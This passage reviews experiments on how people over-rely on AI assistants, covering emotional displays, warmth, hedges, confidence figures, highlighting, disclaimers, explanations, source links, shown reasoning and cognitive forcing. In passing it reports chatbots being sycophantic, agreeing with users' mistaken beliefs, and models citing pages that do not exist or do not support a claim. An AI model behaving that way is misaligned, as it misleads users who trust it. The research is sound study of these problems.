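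### Displayed emotion

A system can also show emotion, such as through a voice, a face or an animation. In *Anger Speaks Louder*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used animated speech bubbles to convey an AI assistant's emotion while keeping its text unemotional. The 147 people who completed the experiment considered four moral dilemmas, such as whether to pay a ransom that would save a hostage but fund more violence. They made a decision and rated their certainty, then decided again after the assistant argued for the opposite choice in an angry, sad or plain bubble.

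The angry bubble moved people's certainty away from their first decision by an average of 0.81 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.34 for the plain bubble. The sad bubble moved it by 0.45 points, which was not clearly different from the plain bubble. Only 9% to 18% of people reversed their decision, depending on the dilemma.

The three groups did not differ detectably in trust, so the angry bubble seems to have influenced people without making them trust the assistant more. People were also poor judges of how the assistant influenced them. Men reported a larger effect on their moral thinking from the angry assistant than women did, and women reported a larger effect from the sad one, but certainty actually shifted by a similar amount in both sexes.

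The experiment doesn't show over-reliance, because a moral dilemma has no agreed answer and becoming less certain may be reasonable. The assistant always disagreed with people, so the result may not apply to one that displays anger or sadness while agreeing with the user. Researchers could test whether displayed emotion makes people accept errors by putting the same bubbles around correct and incorrect factual answers.

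### Choosing a manner

Warmth has benefits. People who had the agreeable AI for three weeks felt better after their conversations than those with the neutral one, and people with severe social anxiety told Wang and colleagues that they valued a chatbot that didn't judge them. Someone who feels comfortable may reveal a symptom or a debt that the system needs to know about to give good advice. People may also avoid a system they find unpleasant, however accurate it is. But over the full three weeks, the agreeable AI improved people's emotional well-being no more than the neutral or challenging AI did.

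A neutral tone is the simplest alternative. It avoids the loss of accuracy found in warm models, and it may reduce users' comfort less than designers fear, since people in Yazan and colleagues' experiment found the neutral chatbot fairly warm. It suits a tool for looking up drug doses better than one for people in distress. But a neutral chatbot can still be sycophantic and agree with a user's mistake, and Sun and Wang's results suggest that people may find its agreement especially convincing.

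Warmth without agreement is meant to keep the comfort an agreeable system gives but remove the false support. The system might acknowledge that a user is worried about a heart attack, then say plainly that coughing won't prevent one. Some evidence suggests that users would accept this. The novices in Bo and colleagues' study enjoyed the correcting chatbot about as much as the agreeable one, although 24 people are too few to rule out a modest difference. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment with imagined disputes, a friendly, human-like style seems to have raised trust in the AI's morals mainly when the AI disagreed. The style did not change how right people thought they were.

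A system that is both warm and accurate may be hard to build. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained models on replies rewritten to sound warmer. The rewrites were meant to keep the original facts, but the models still made more mistakes. The researchers suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They haven't tested either method.

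Letting users set the style respects their preferences, but many would choose the version that agrees with them. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore doubt that style options alone will reduce sycophancy. A product could offer a choice of tone but correct users to the same standard in every setting. Developers would still need to test each setting, because changing the tone can also change the answers. The test messages would need to include sadness and mistaken beliefs as well as plain questions.

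## Choosing what to show beside an answer: confidence, reasons and sources

A neutral, candid manner may stop users from trusting a chatbot for the wrong reasons, but it won't help the quiz-writer decide whether Johnny Cash was Canadian. Designers can put two kinds of information beside the answer that might help. A signal shows how likely the answer is to be right, for example with the words "I'm not sure, but", a figure of 55%, or a name highlighted in red. Checking material lets users test the answer against a reason, the model's step-by-step reasoning, or a source such as a linked biography of Cash.

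The quiz-writer can act on a signal in a second but has to take it on trust. Reading the biography takes longer, but it would show that Cash was born in Arkansas. But people often treat material meant for checking an answer as a signal. They assume the answer must be right because it comes with an explanation or a link, which they never read.

### What makes a signal useful

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and marks 10 answers as doubtful. If the marks are random, about one will fall on a wrong answer and nine on right ones, so a user who rejects every marked answer loses nine good answers to avoid one error. If the marks are accurate enough that six fall on wrong answers, the same user loses four good answers and avoids six errors. A user who checks the marked answers instead of rejecting them would find about one error in the first case and six in the second.

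A signal can track accuracy in two ways. It is well calibrated if answers marked "70%" are right about 70% of the time. It discriminates well if right answers usually get higher figures than wrong ones. If 90 of the chatbot's 100 answers are right, it could mark them all "90%" and be perfectly calibrated, but the figure would not help users choose which answers to check.

### What models know and what users think they know

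A language model's internal probabilities give some information about which of its answers are right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information reaches users. For multiple-choice questions, they recorded the probability the model gave to each answer letter. For short trivia answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". The 301 participants saw the question and the model's explanation, but not these probabilities, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o.

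The discrimination score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' normal explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, only slightly better than guessing.

People's estimates were also less well calibrated than the models' probabilities, and on the multiple-choice questions they were mostly too high. Steyvers described this to UC Irvine (2025) as a "disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know". Part of the overestimate may come from the choice of questions, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure. As a result, the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and participants may reasonably have expected better.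 The choice of questions wouldn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In a second set of experiments, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. People were more confident when the wording was more certain. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although people who read long explanations (0.54) were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who read only the answer and the opening phrase (0.57).

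Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system whose wording matched its probabilities. They kept only the cases in which a participant had happened to see cautious wording on a low-probability answer, moderate wording on a medium-probability one, or confident wording on a high-probability one. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. The simulation does not show how people would respond to a system that always matched its wording to its probabilities.

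Better estimates did not lead to better answers in the multiple-choice experiments. Participants chose their own answers after seeing the model's, and they were no more accurate when the wording matched the probabilities. Most knew too little about subjects such as physics to improve on a doubtful answer. When they rejected the model's choice, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning is useful only to someone who can act on it, as the quiz-writer could by looking Cash up or dropping the question. These participants had to answer from what they knew.

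### Hedges in words

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resource. Three of the four groups also saw answers from an AI search engine, which the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. Four of the eight answers were wrong. In two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

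| | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer was correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |

First-person hedges lowered agreement and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. Because the AI was wrong on exactly half the questions, we can use the table's two columns to estimate agreement with right and wrong answers separately. Agreement with wrong answers must have fallen from about 67% without hedges to about 52% with first-person ones, while agreement with right answers stayed around 95% or higher. These figures are approximate because the percentages in the table are estimates from a statistical model, but Kim and colleagues also attribute the gain in accuracy to less over-reliance, based on an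 exploratory analysis.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so the hedges didn't indicate which answers were wrong. The hedges probably helped by prompting people to check other sources. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. They were about equally accurate on both (75.7% and 73.6%), so the hedges may have made them more careful throughout. This worked because the AI was wrong half the time and people could search the web. If an AI were right 97% of the time, random hedges would mostly send people to check correct answers.

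First-person hedges also made people less inclined to use the system again (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges), even though they rated it about equally trustworthy. The impersonal hedge didn't have this effect, so a company might prefer it, but it did less to improve accuracy in this experiment.

Designers also have to decide which words to use for each probability. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested how often people relied on answers that opened with different phrases.

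| Opening phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

Almost everyone rejected answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". A system that used this phrase for answers with a 60% chance of being right would cause a lot of under-reliance. People treated "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular confidence, much like "I'm fairly sure it's". The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may mean little, because every figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests that each phrase was judged only about 25 times.

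A number avoids this ambiguity. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which numerical confidence made people better at answering questions and judging whether a text was positive or negative. They also note that people, even experts, often misread numbers and charts of uncertainty. A single figure is harder to use with open-ended output. If a travel itinerary contains 30 facts and is labeled "80%", the user still doesn't know whether to check the museum's opening hours or the train times.

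### Highlights, disclaimers and withheld answers

Highlighting tries to solve this problem by marking the doubtful words. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared it with two other ways of reducing over-reliance, using 400 people and advice from GPT-4o. One group saw plain advice, and each of the others saw it with one of these changes:

- **Disclaimer.** The same sentence followed every piece of advice, reminding people to verify the information because the AI might not know their full situation.
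- **Highlighting.** Words to which the model had given a probability below about 37% appeared in red, and those below about 61% in pink.
- **Implicit answer.** The AI argued for an answer without naming it, or set out a calculation without the last step.

Each person attempted two difficult reasoning questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. They answered alone, then saw the advice and answered again, and could earn a small bonus for accuracy. On the reasoning questions, half the advice was right.

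Bo and colleagues calculated relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance much as Schemmer and colleagues had. But the reasoning questions had five options, so the user and the AI could give different wrong answers. Bo and colleagues counted a switch from one wrong answer to another as over-reliance.

| Reasoning questions | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% |
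| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and implicit answers each clearly reduced over-reliance, but people also followed less of the helpful advice. Relative AI reliance fell by 14 and 8 percentage points, respectively, though each drop could have been due to chance. With the disclaimer, both rates were higher than with plain advice.

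Bo and colleagues combined the two rates by dividing how often people followed helpful advice by how often they followed unhelpful advice. A ratio of 1 means people followed both equally often. The ratio was 1.17 with plain advice, 1.62 with the disclaimer, 1.35 with highlighting and 1.54 with implicit answers. Only the disclaimer's improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.04). This is weak evidence that disclaimers work, because the result is close to the threshold and the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for how many they made.

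None of the changes clearly affected the number of correct final answers. Across all groups, people were right 36.0% of the time alone and 46.1% with advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

In the jar task, people could move part of the way towards the AI's estimate. Someone who first guesses 400, sees advice of 600 and settles on 500 has moved halfway, which researchers call a weight of advice of 0.5. The formula is

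*weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)*

The results depend on whether following advice means moving towards it at all or adopting it almost completely.

| Jar estimates | Moved towards helpful advice | Moved towards unhelpful advice | Fully adopted helpful advice | Fully adopted unhelpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 91% | 85% | 47% | 32% |
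| Disclaimer | 91% | 78% | 39% | 21% |
| Highlighting | 93% | 77% | 30% | 23% |
| Implicit answer | 67% | 57% | 34% | 33% |

Implicit answers, which left people to finish the calculation themselves, made them more likely to ignore the advice altogether, whether or not it would have helped. Some probably decided the calculation wasn't worth the trouble. Highlighting made people less willing to adopt helpful advice in full, and the disclaimer reduced full adoption of unhelpful advice. None of these changes clearly made people better at telling helpful estimates from unhelpful ones.

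People who saw highlighting also rated the advice less accurate and less helpful than those who saw plain advice. On the reasoning questions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the AI than after they made the right choice. One likely reason for these problems is that a word's probability doesn't measure whether a claim is true. A model might divide probability between "large" and "big" in a true sentence, but give every word of a false one a high probability. Participants also didn't know how the system chose the highlighted words. Bo and colleagues mention earlier programming research in which highlighting the parts users were likely to edit worked better.

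A disclaimer that never changes can't show which answers are more likely to be wrong. At best it reminds people to think, as Kim and colleagues' random hedges did. But their experiment took about ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message they see every day. In Liao and Sundar's health experiment, a small warning icon did not lower trust in false answers even on first use.

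### Explanations and links to sources

Material that helps users check an answer could in principle avoid these problems, because they can judge the answer for themselves. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT. The participants looked for sources and became suspicious when an explanation contradicted itself. The researchers then tested the effects of sources and self-contradictory explanations on 308 people, using a fictional AI called Theta.

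Each person answered eight difficult two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta was right on half of them. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
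| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. Without sources, people followed wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study.

The best choice for accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. In the experiment, people averaged 52.6% correct with sources alone and 51.5% with sources and explanations. If they behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would average 69.2% with sources alone and 74.2% with both, because the explanations would mostly support correct answers. But people might behave differently with a better AI, and both figures are far below the 90% they would get by accepting every answer. Sources alone could still be better where accepting an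 error does much more harm than rejecting a right answer.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a source link, and only 45 clicked at least one in all four tasks that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked still accepted its answer most of the time, but they got 37.0% of the answers right, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so the difference may partly reflect who clicked rather than the effect of clicking.

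The links in this experiment were mostly accurate and relevant, but models sometimes cite pages that don't exist or don't support the claim, and a user who never clicks can't tell. Links and explanations also made people feel better about wrong answers. When Theta was wrong, 65.3% of people who saw only the answer would have asked a follow-up question, compared with 25.6% of those who also saw an explanation and sources.

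Some explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People often missed these contradictions. They agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. This comparison is less secure than the others because the contradictions arose by chance, in only three of the 12 wrong explanations, so differences between the questions may account for some of the difference in agreement.

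Older adults may find links and warnings harder to use, particularly on a phone. In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed screenshots of a chatbot to 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over. Half saw two plain answers, one about travel or services and one about sleep. The other half saw the same answers with source labels and a short panel advising them to check the information.

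People who saw the additions were slightly more inclined to verify the answers than those who didn't (4.72 out of 7, compared with 4.41) and rated the answers slightly less trustworthy, but they were about as willing to follow the advice (4.97, compared with 5.03). More of them opened a panel of source information (42%, compared with 27%), although this difference could have been due to chance. They found the screen just as readable and understood the answers equally well.

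The placeholder labels, such as "authoritative source A", had no real sources behind them, so the experiment could not show whether older adults can use links to catch an error. It does suggest that a plain-language reminder needn't make a screen harder for them to read. A product should not copy the placeholder labels, which could make an unsupported answer look well sourced.

### Showing the model's reasoning

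Many chatbots now show a version of the reasoning that comes before the answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, it may include doubts and changes of direction, which could help users spot a weak answer. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this on 752 people who acted as hiring managers.

Participants predicted whether job candidates would be hired, using 10 past decisions as a guide. For the first 20 candidates, both they and the AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, saw ratings of education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating of personality fit, which counted for more than either of the others. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating. Participants made their own prediction, saw the AI's recommendation with no, brief or extensive reasoning, and then made a final decision.

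| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement when only people saw personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from seeing personality fit, in percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People sensibly relied on the AI less once they knew more than it did, but showing them its reasoning weakened this effect. The reasoning couldn't have given them any information about personality fit, so it was no good reason to set aside what they knew. Brief reasoning raised agreement about as much as extensive reasoning, so shortening it didn't help.

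The effect was modest, about one extra agreement in every 25 decisions. The smaller gain in accuracy may also exaggerate the harm, because reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate on the first 20 candidates, when following the AI was usually wise, leaving less room to improve on the next 20. Chen and colleagues' hiring rule was artificial, and an experienced recruiter might defend a personal impression more firmly. Still, many professionals know things about a client, a patient or a colleague that they haven't typed into the chatbot, and most products don't show what is missing.

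Reasoning can also contain mistakes. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture of a social situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and its reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

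| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (out of 7) | Trust (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed most contradictions and invented details but missed most omissions. Being asked about errors probably made them look harder than they would in ordinary use. People who overlooked a flaw agreed with the verdict, and trusted the system, about as much as those who had read sound reasoning. Omissions were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined the reasoning of six recent models.

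The researchers also varied the tone. People reported an error in 50.4% of cases when the wording was hedged, 47.0% when neutral and 40.5% when confident. Tone made no clear difference to agreement or trust. The percentages appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms rather than more missed errors.

Agreement with the verdict was strongly correlated with trust in the system (0.82), and people who agreed were somewhat less likely to report an error. The experiment can't show whether agreeing led people to stop looking for errors or finding none led them to agree. Agreement also isn't clear evidence of over-reliance, because the verdicts were moral judgements.

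A product could use a second model to mark flaws, but omissions are hard for models to detect too. When prompted specifically to look for missing steps, a model found 90% of them, but it also reported an error in half of the sound explanations. Users would soon learn to ignore marks that appear on so much sound reasoning.

### Evidence for each claim

A link to a 16-page paper leaves the reader to do most of the checking. PaperTrail, an interface for asking questions about scientific papers, reduces this work by splitting both the AI's answer and the papers into separate claims. It matches each claim in the answer to evidence from the papers and marks claims that have none. It also shows relevant claims in the papers that are missing from the answer, which should help readers notice omissions they would usually miss.

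Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested the PaperTrail interface with 26 NASA researchers and engineers. Each participant edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, based on four papers about exploring Mars. They used PaperTrail for one draft and, for the other, an interface with ordinary citations that opened the relevant passage when clicked.

| | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
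|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (out of 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (out of 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust and usability fell, but reliance and confidence did not clearly change. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning a crowded new interface in about 20 minutes left people little energy for editing. They also suggest that a transparent interface may have seemed reliable while making people doubt the AI, or may have reassured some people and alarmed others.

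The reliance score offers another possible explanation. It compares the draft with the finished text word by word, ignoring common words such as "the":

*reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced ÷ length of the longer text)*

Suppose a draft has 150 words, not counting common ones, and an editor corrects its three false claims by replacing six words. The score would be 0.96, which looks like almost complete reliance even though the editor caught every error. Another editor could polish the style, keep all three errors and score much lower. The study therefore shows that PaperTrail didn't make people rewrite more, but not whether it helped them find mistakes. With only 26 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate change in rewriting.

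PaperTrail also makes mistakes. In one test, its method found 88% of the claims that people had marked in scientific texts. Of the claims it extracted, 63% matched a marked claim, and many of the rest were valid claims that people had left out or combined. But a missed claim could make a supported answer look unsupported, or hide an omission, so users would sometimes have to check PaperTrail's results themselves.

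### When an explanation helps

In these experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance when they made errors easier to find and increased it when they only made the answer more persuasive. The display in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes reduced over-reliance by making wrong paths easy to spot. But checking a fluent argument for a wrong answer to a law school question can take as long as solving the problem.

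An explanation can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it looks different when the answer is wrong. Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment used 24 explanations, half of them for wrong answers. All three that contradicted themselves supported wrong answers, so a reader who noticed a contradiction could safely reject the answer. Of the 21 consistent explanations, 12 supported right answers and nine supported wrong ones, so finding no contradiction should have raised a reader's confidence only from 50% to 57%. Yet people accepted more than four fifths of the wrong answers that came with consistent explanations.

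The hiring experiment shows another limit, because Gemini's reasoning could be sound about the factors it covered and still lead to a bad decision when it left out personality fit. More detailed reasoning about education and experience would not have exposed the omission. The display would have had to state prominently, beside each recommendation, that the AI had not considered personality fit.

A PaperTrail user who finds an unsupported claim still has to read the evidence and rewrite the sentence. When that takes too long, people may keep a claim they doubt. An interface that put the relevant passage and an editable correction next to the claim might change behaviour more than one that only marked the problem.

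Before running a full reliance experiment, a team can test whether a proposed explanation helps people find errors. It could give people a mixture of right and wrong answers, with and without the explanation, and ask them to find the wrong ones. If the explanation makes them more confident but no better or faster at finding errors, it is mainly persuasive.

### Comparing the options

A quiz-writer is probably best served by a link that opens at the passage giving Cash's birthplace, because it lets them settle the question in seconds. A doctor deciding on a treatment may need a reminder of what information about the patient the AI lacks. When users can't practically check an answer, a well-calibrated confidence signal can at least help them decide when to ask somebody else.

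| What the interface shows | Benefit | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge in words | Easy to understand, and can prompt users to look elsewhere | The wording doesn't match the chance of error, or users have no way to act on it |
| Numerical confidence | Can separate a 60% chance from a 90% one | Users misread it, or one figure covers many separate claims |
| Highlighted words | Directs attention to part of a long answer | It marks unusual wording instead of doubtful facts |
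| Standing disclaimer | Cheap, and takes almost no time to read | It is identical on right and wrong answers, and users stop noticing it |
| Argument without the final answer | Makes users work towards their own answer | Users ignore good advice because extracting it takes too much effort |
| Explanation | Can expose a contradiction or a faulty step | It makes wrong answers more convincing |
| Model's reasoning | Shows which facts and steps led to the answer | Users give too little weight to what they know and the AI doesn't |
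| Links to sources | Let users check against something other than the AI | Most users don't open them, and some links don't support the answer |
| Evidence for each claim | Can reveal unsupported claims and omissions | It clutters the screen, and users keep text they have come to doubt |

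## Deciding when to make the user think first

Sources and explanations help only people who look at them, and many people don't. Cognitive forcing requires users to think before they can see or accept the AI's answer. A chatbot could ask the quiz-writer to suggest a singer first, wait half a minute before showing its own suggestion, or show it only on request.

An interface can make users think first by asking for their own answer, delaying the AI's answer, or showing it only on request. Someone listing Canadian musicians for a quiz who has already thought of Neil Young may question the AI's suggestion of Johnny Cash. A delay gives people time to form a guess, and people who have to request the answer may try the question first. All three steps could also reduce anchoring, the tendency for the first answer a person sees to pull later judgements towards it. But they slow users down whether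 the AI is right or wrong.

### The original experiment

The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make doctors pause before they settle on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrate, and replaced it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, making each choice from a list of about 10. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. Otherwise, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested removing something else.

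Two of the designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these added a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The other three used cognitive forcing:

- **Update.** People answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait.** People saw the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.
- **On demand.** People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

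The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think first reduced over-reliance but barely changed overall accuracy, and people with no AI still did far better on the questions the AI got wrong. A quarter of the scored questions came with a wrong suggestion, so the averages imply that when the AI was right, people were correct about 72% of the time with immediate suggestions and 67% with forcing. That drop could be due to chance, but it would explain why reducing over-reliance didn't raise overall accuracy. The three forcing designs did not differ detectably, so the experiment can't show whether answering first works better than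 waiting.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The average ratings support this only weakly. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted them less and were less inclined to use them frequently, but both of these differences could have been due to chance. The stronger evidence is that people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong.

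Forcing also helped some people more than others. Among those who enjoy effortful thinking, the share who got the whole replacement right despite a wrong suggestion rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could have been chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient to remove, so the difference may come from the harder second choice of what to replace it with.

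### When answering first backfired

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, isolated the effect of answering before seeing an AI's prediction. The 298 participants imagined working in a university's student support office and predicted from 15 students' records who would graduate and who would drop out. A simulated AI was right about 11 of the 15. About half the participants saw its prediction immediately, while the others predicted first and could then change their answer. About half of each group also saw an explanation that highlighted three facts that fitted the prediction.

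The paper's summary reports no evidence that answering first reduces over-reliance, but the detailed results show that it raised the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 58%. People who answered first also took longer to finish the study, averaging 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8 for the other group. They were right 67% of the time before they saw the AI's prediction. Across both groups, final accuracy was 73%, the same as the AI's.

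The two experiments differed in several ways that might explain the conflict.

| | Meals | Student records |
|---|---|---|
| Number of options | About 10 for each choice | 2 |
| AI's accuracy | 75% | 73% |
| People's accuracy alone | 42% | 67% |
| Visible sign of an AI error | An ingredient on the plate was missing from the AI's list | None |
| Explanations | In every AI design | For half the participants |
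| What the researchers compared | Three forcing designs with immediate suggestions | Answering first with immediate predictions |

The AI's accuracy was too similar to explain much of the difference. Explanations are also an unlikely cause, because answering first increased over-reliance with or without them. The difference most plausibly depends on whether thinking harder could expose the AI's error. Someone studying a photograph might notice rice that the AI had missed, but someone studying a student's grades might reach the AI's wrong prediction independently and then feel surer when the AI agreed. With only two options, anyone who answers wrongly when the AI is wrong gives the same answer as the AI.

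Spillner and colleagues suggest instead that people who had already spent time on a case became more willing to consider the AI's output. Neither experiment tested these explanations. Everyone in the student study also saw the same four wrong predictions, so something peculiar to those cases may have affected the result.

Knowledge of the subject might also matter, although participants' ratings of their own knowledge had no clear link to over-reliance. Spillner and colleagues cite an earlier study in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often when they answered first. Lower agreement isn't necessarily an improvement, but an expert's first answer is more likely to be worth keeping than a novice's.

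### Questions about longer output

Few people want to write a report before seeing the AI's draft of it, so for longer output, designers can ask the user about something smaller, such as the plan that many systems now show before they carry out a request. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about what the plan assumed, a second considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth had no questions.

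The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without increasing mental effort. For example, a plan for analysing reviews might depend on the assumption that the most frequent complaint is the most serious, and a user who notices this knows what to look for in the draft. Asking both kinds of question was no better and may have been worse. Users considered the "what if" question more helpful, though, so a team that chose a design by user preference would probably have picked the less effective one.

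A system can also raise objections itself. Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) call such objections provocations in *It makes you think*. They built a tool for making shortlists, such as which job applicants to interview, in which an AI suggests factors for ranking the candidates. In one version, each factor came with a one- or two-sentence criticism about its risks, biases or limits. The criticisms were plain warnings that users could ignore, so this is a milder intervention than forcing.

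In a study of 24 people by Drosos and colleagues, the criticisms prompted some to question the AI's suggestions and their own reasoning. How people responded depended on how urgent and important the task was, how much they knew, whether they could act on the criticism, and how responsible they felt for the result. The study examined how people experienced the criticisms, so it doesn't show that anyone made a better shortlist. Drosos and colleagues cite earlier work by Danry and colleagues, who found that people judged logic better when an AI phrased its explanations as questions.

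Other prompts draw attention to the user's own thinking. *Mind Over Machine* (Schneider and Kharlamova, 2025), a pilot study, tested a more prominent version of ChatGPT's warning about possible errors. People took longer to respond and did more to regulate their own work. The researchers interpret this as better metacognition, or awareness and control of one's own thinking. Slower responses are a promising sign, but people can spend longer on an answer and still accept its mistakes.

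### Checking one claim at a time

Another approach is to divide a task into parts that the user can judge separately. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested a "Multi-Step Transparent" workflow with 233 people who checked 10 factual claims against extracts from Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 split each claim into three smaller ones. A claim about the luxury travel company Belmond became separate claims about its change of name, its business and its Irish train. A second model judged each part, and the system combined the results into a verdict on the whole claim. Seven of the 10 verdicts were right.

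Everyone gave an answer before seeing the AI's verdict, so the experiment compared different ways of preparing that answer. The control group judged each claim as a whole and then saw only the verdict. A second group did the same but also saw the AI's judgement of each part. A third group used the full workflow, judging each part before seeing the AI's judgements. A fourth did the same and also rated how useful each extract was.

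| Group | Correct when the AI was wrong (3 claims) | Correct when the AI was right (7 claims) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 34% | 86% | 71% |
| AI's steps shown | 24% | 86% | 67% |
| User judges each step | 34% | 80% | 66% |
| User judges each step and rates the extracts | 32% | 74% | 62% |

He et al. conclude that the workflow can help when the AI's advice is misleading. People did better with it than when they were shown the AI's steps without having to do them. But it didn't consistently improve on the control group. On a misleading verdict about a moth, accuracy was 26% with the workflow and 9% in the control group, while on one about Belmond it was 15% with the workflow and 33% in the control group. Over all three misleading verdicts, the two groups did equally well.

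The workflow also made people less accurate when the AI was right, apparently because people who misjudged a part then distrusted a correct verdict. Among people who judged the steps themselves, the half who judged them more accurately got 70% of the claims right, compared with 58% for the other half. Better fact-checkers would probably do better with any design, so this doesn't show that the workflow helped them. Rating the extracts increased mental effort and lowered accuracy further.

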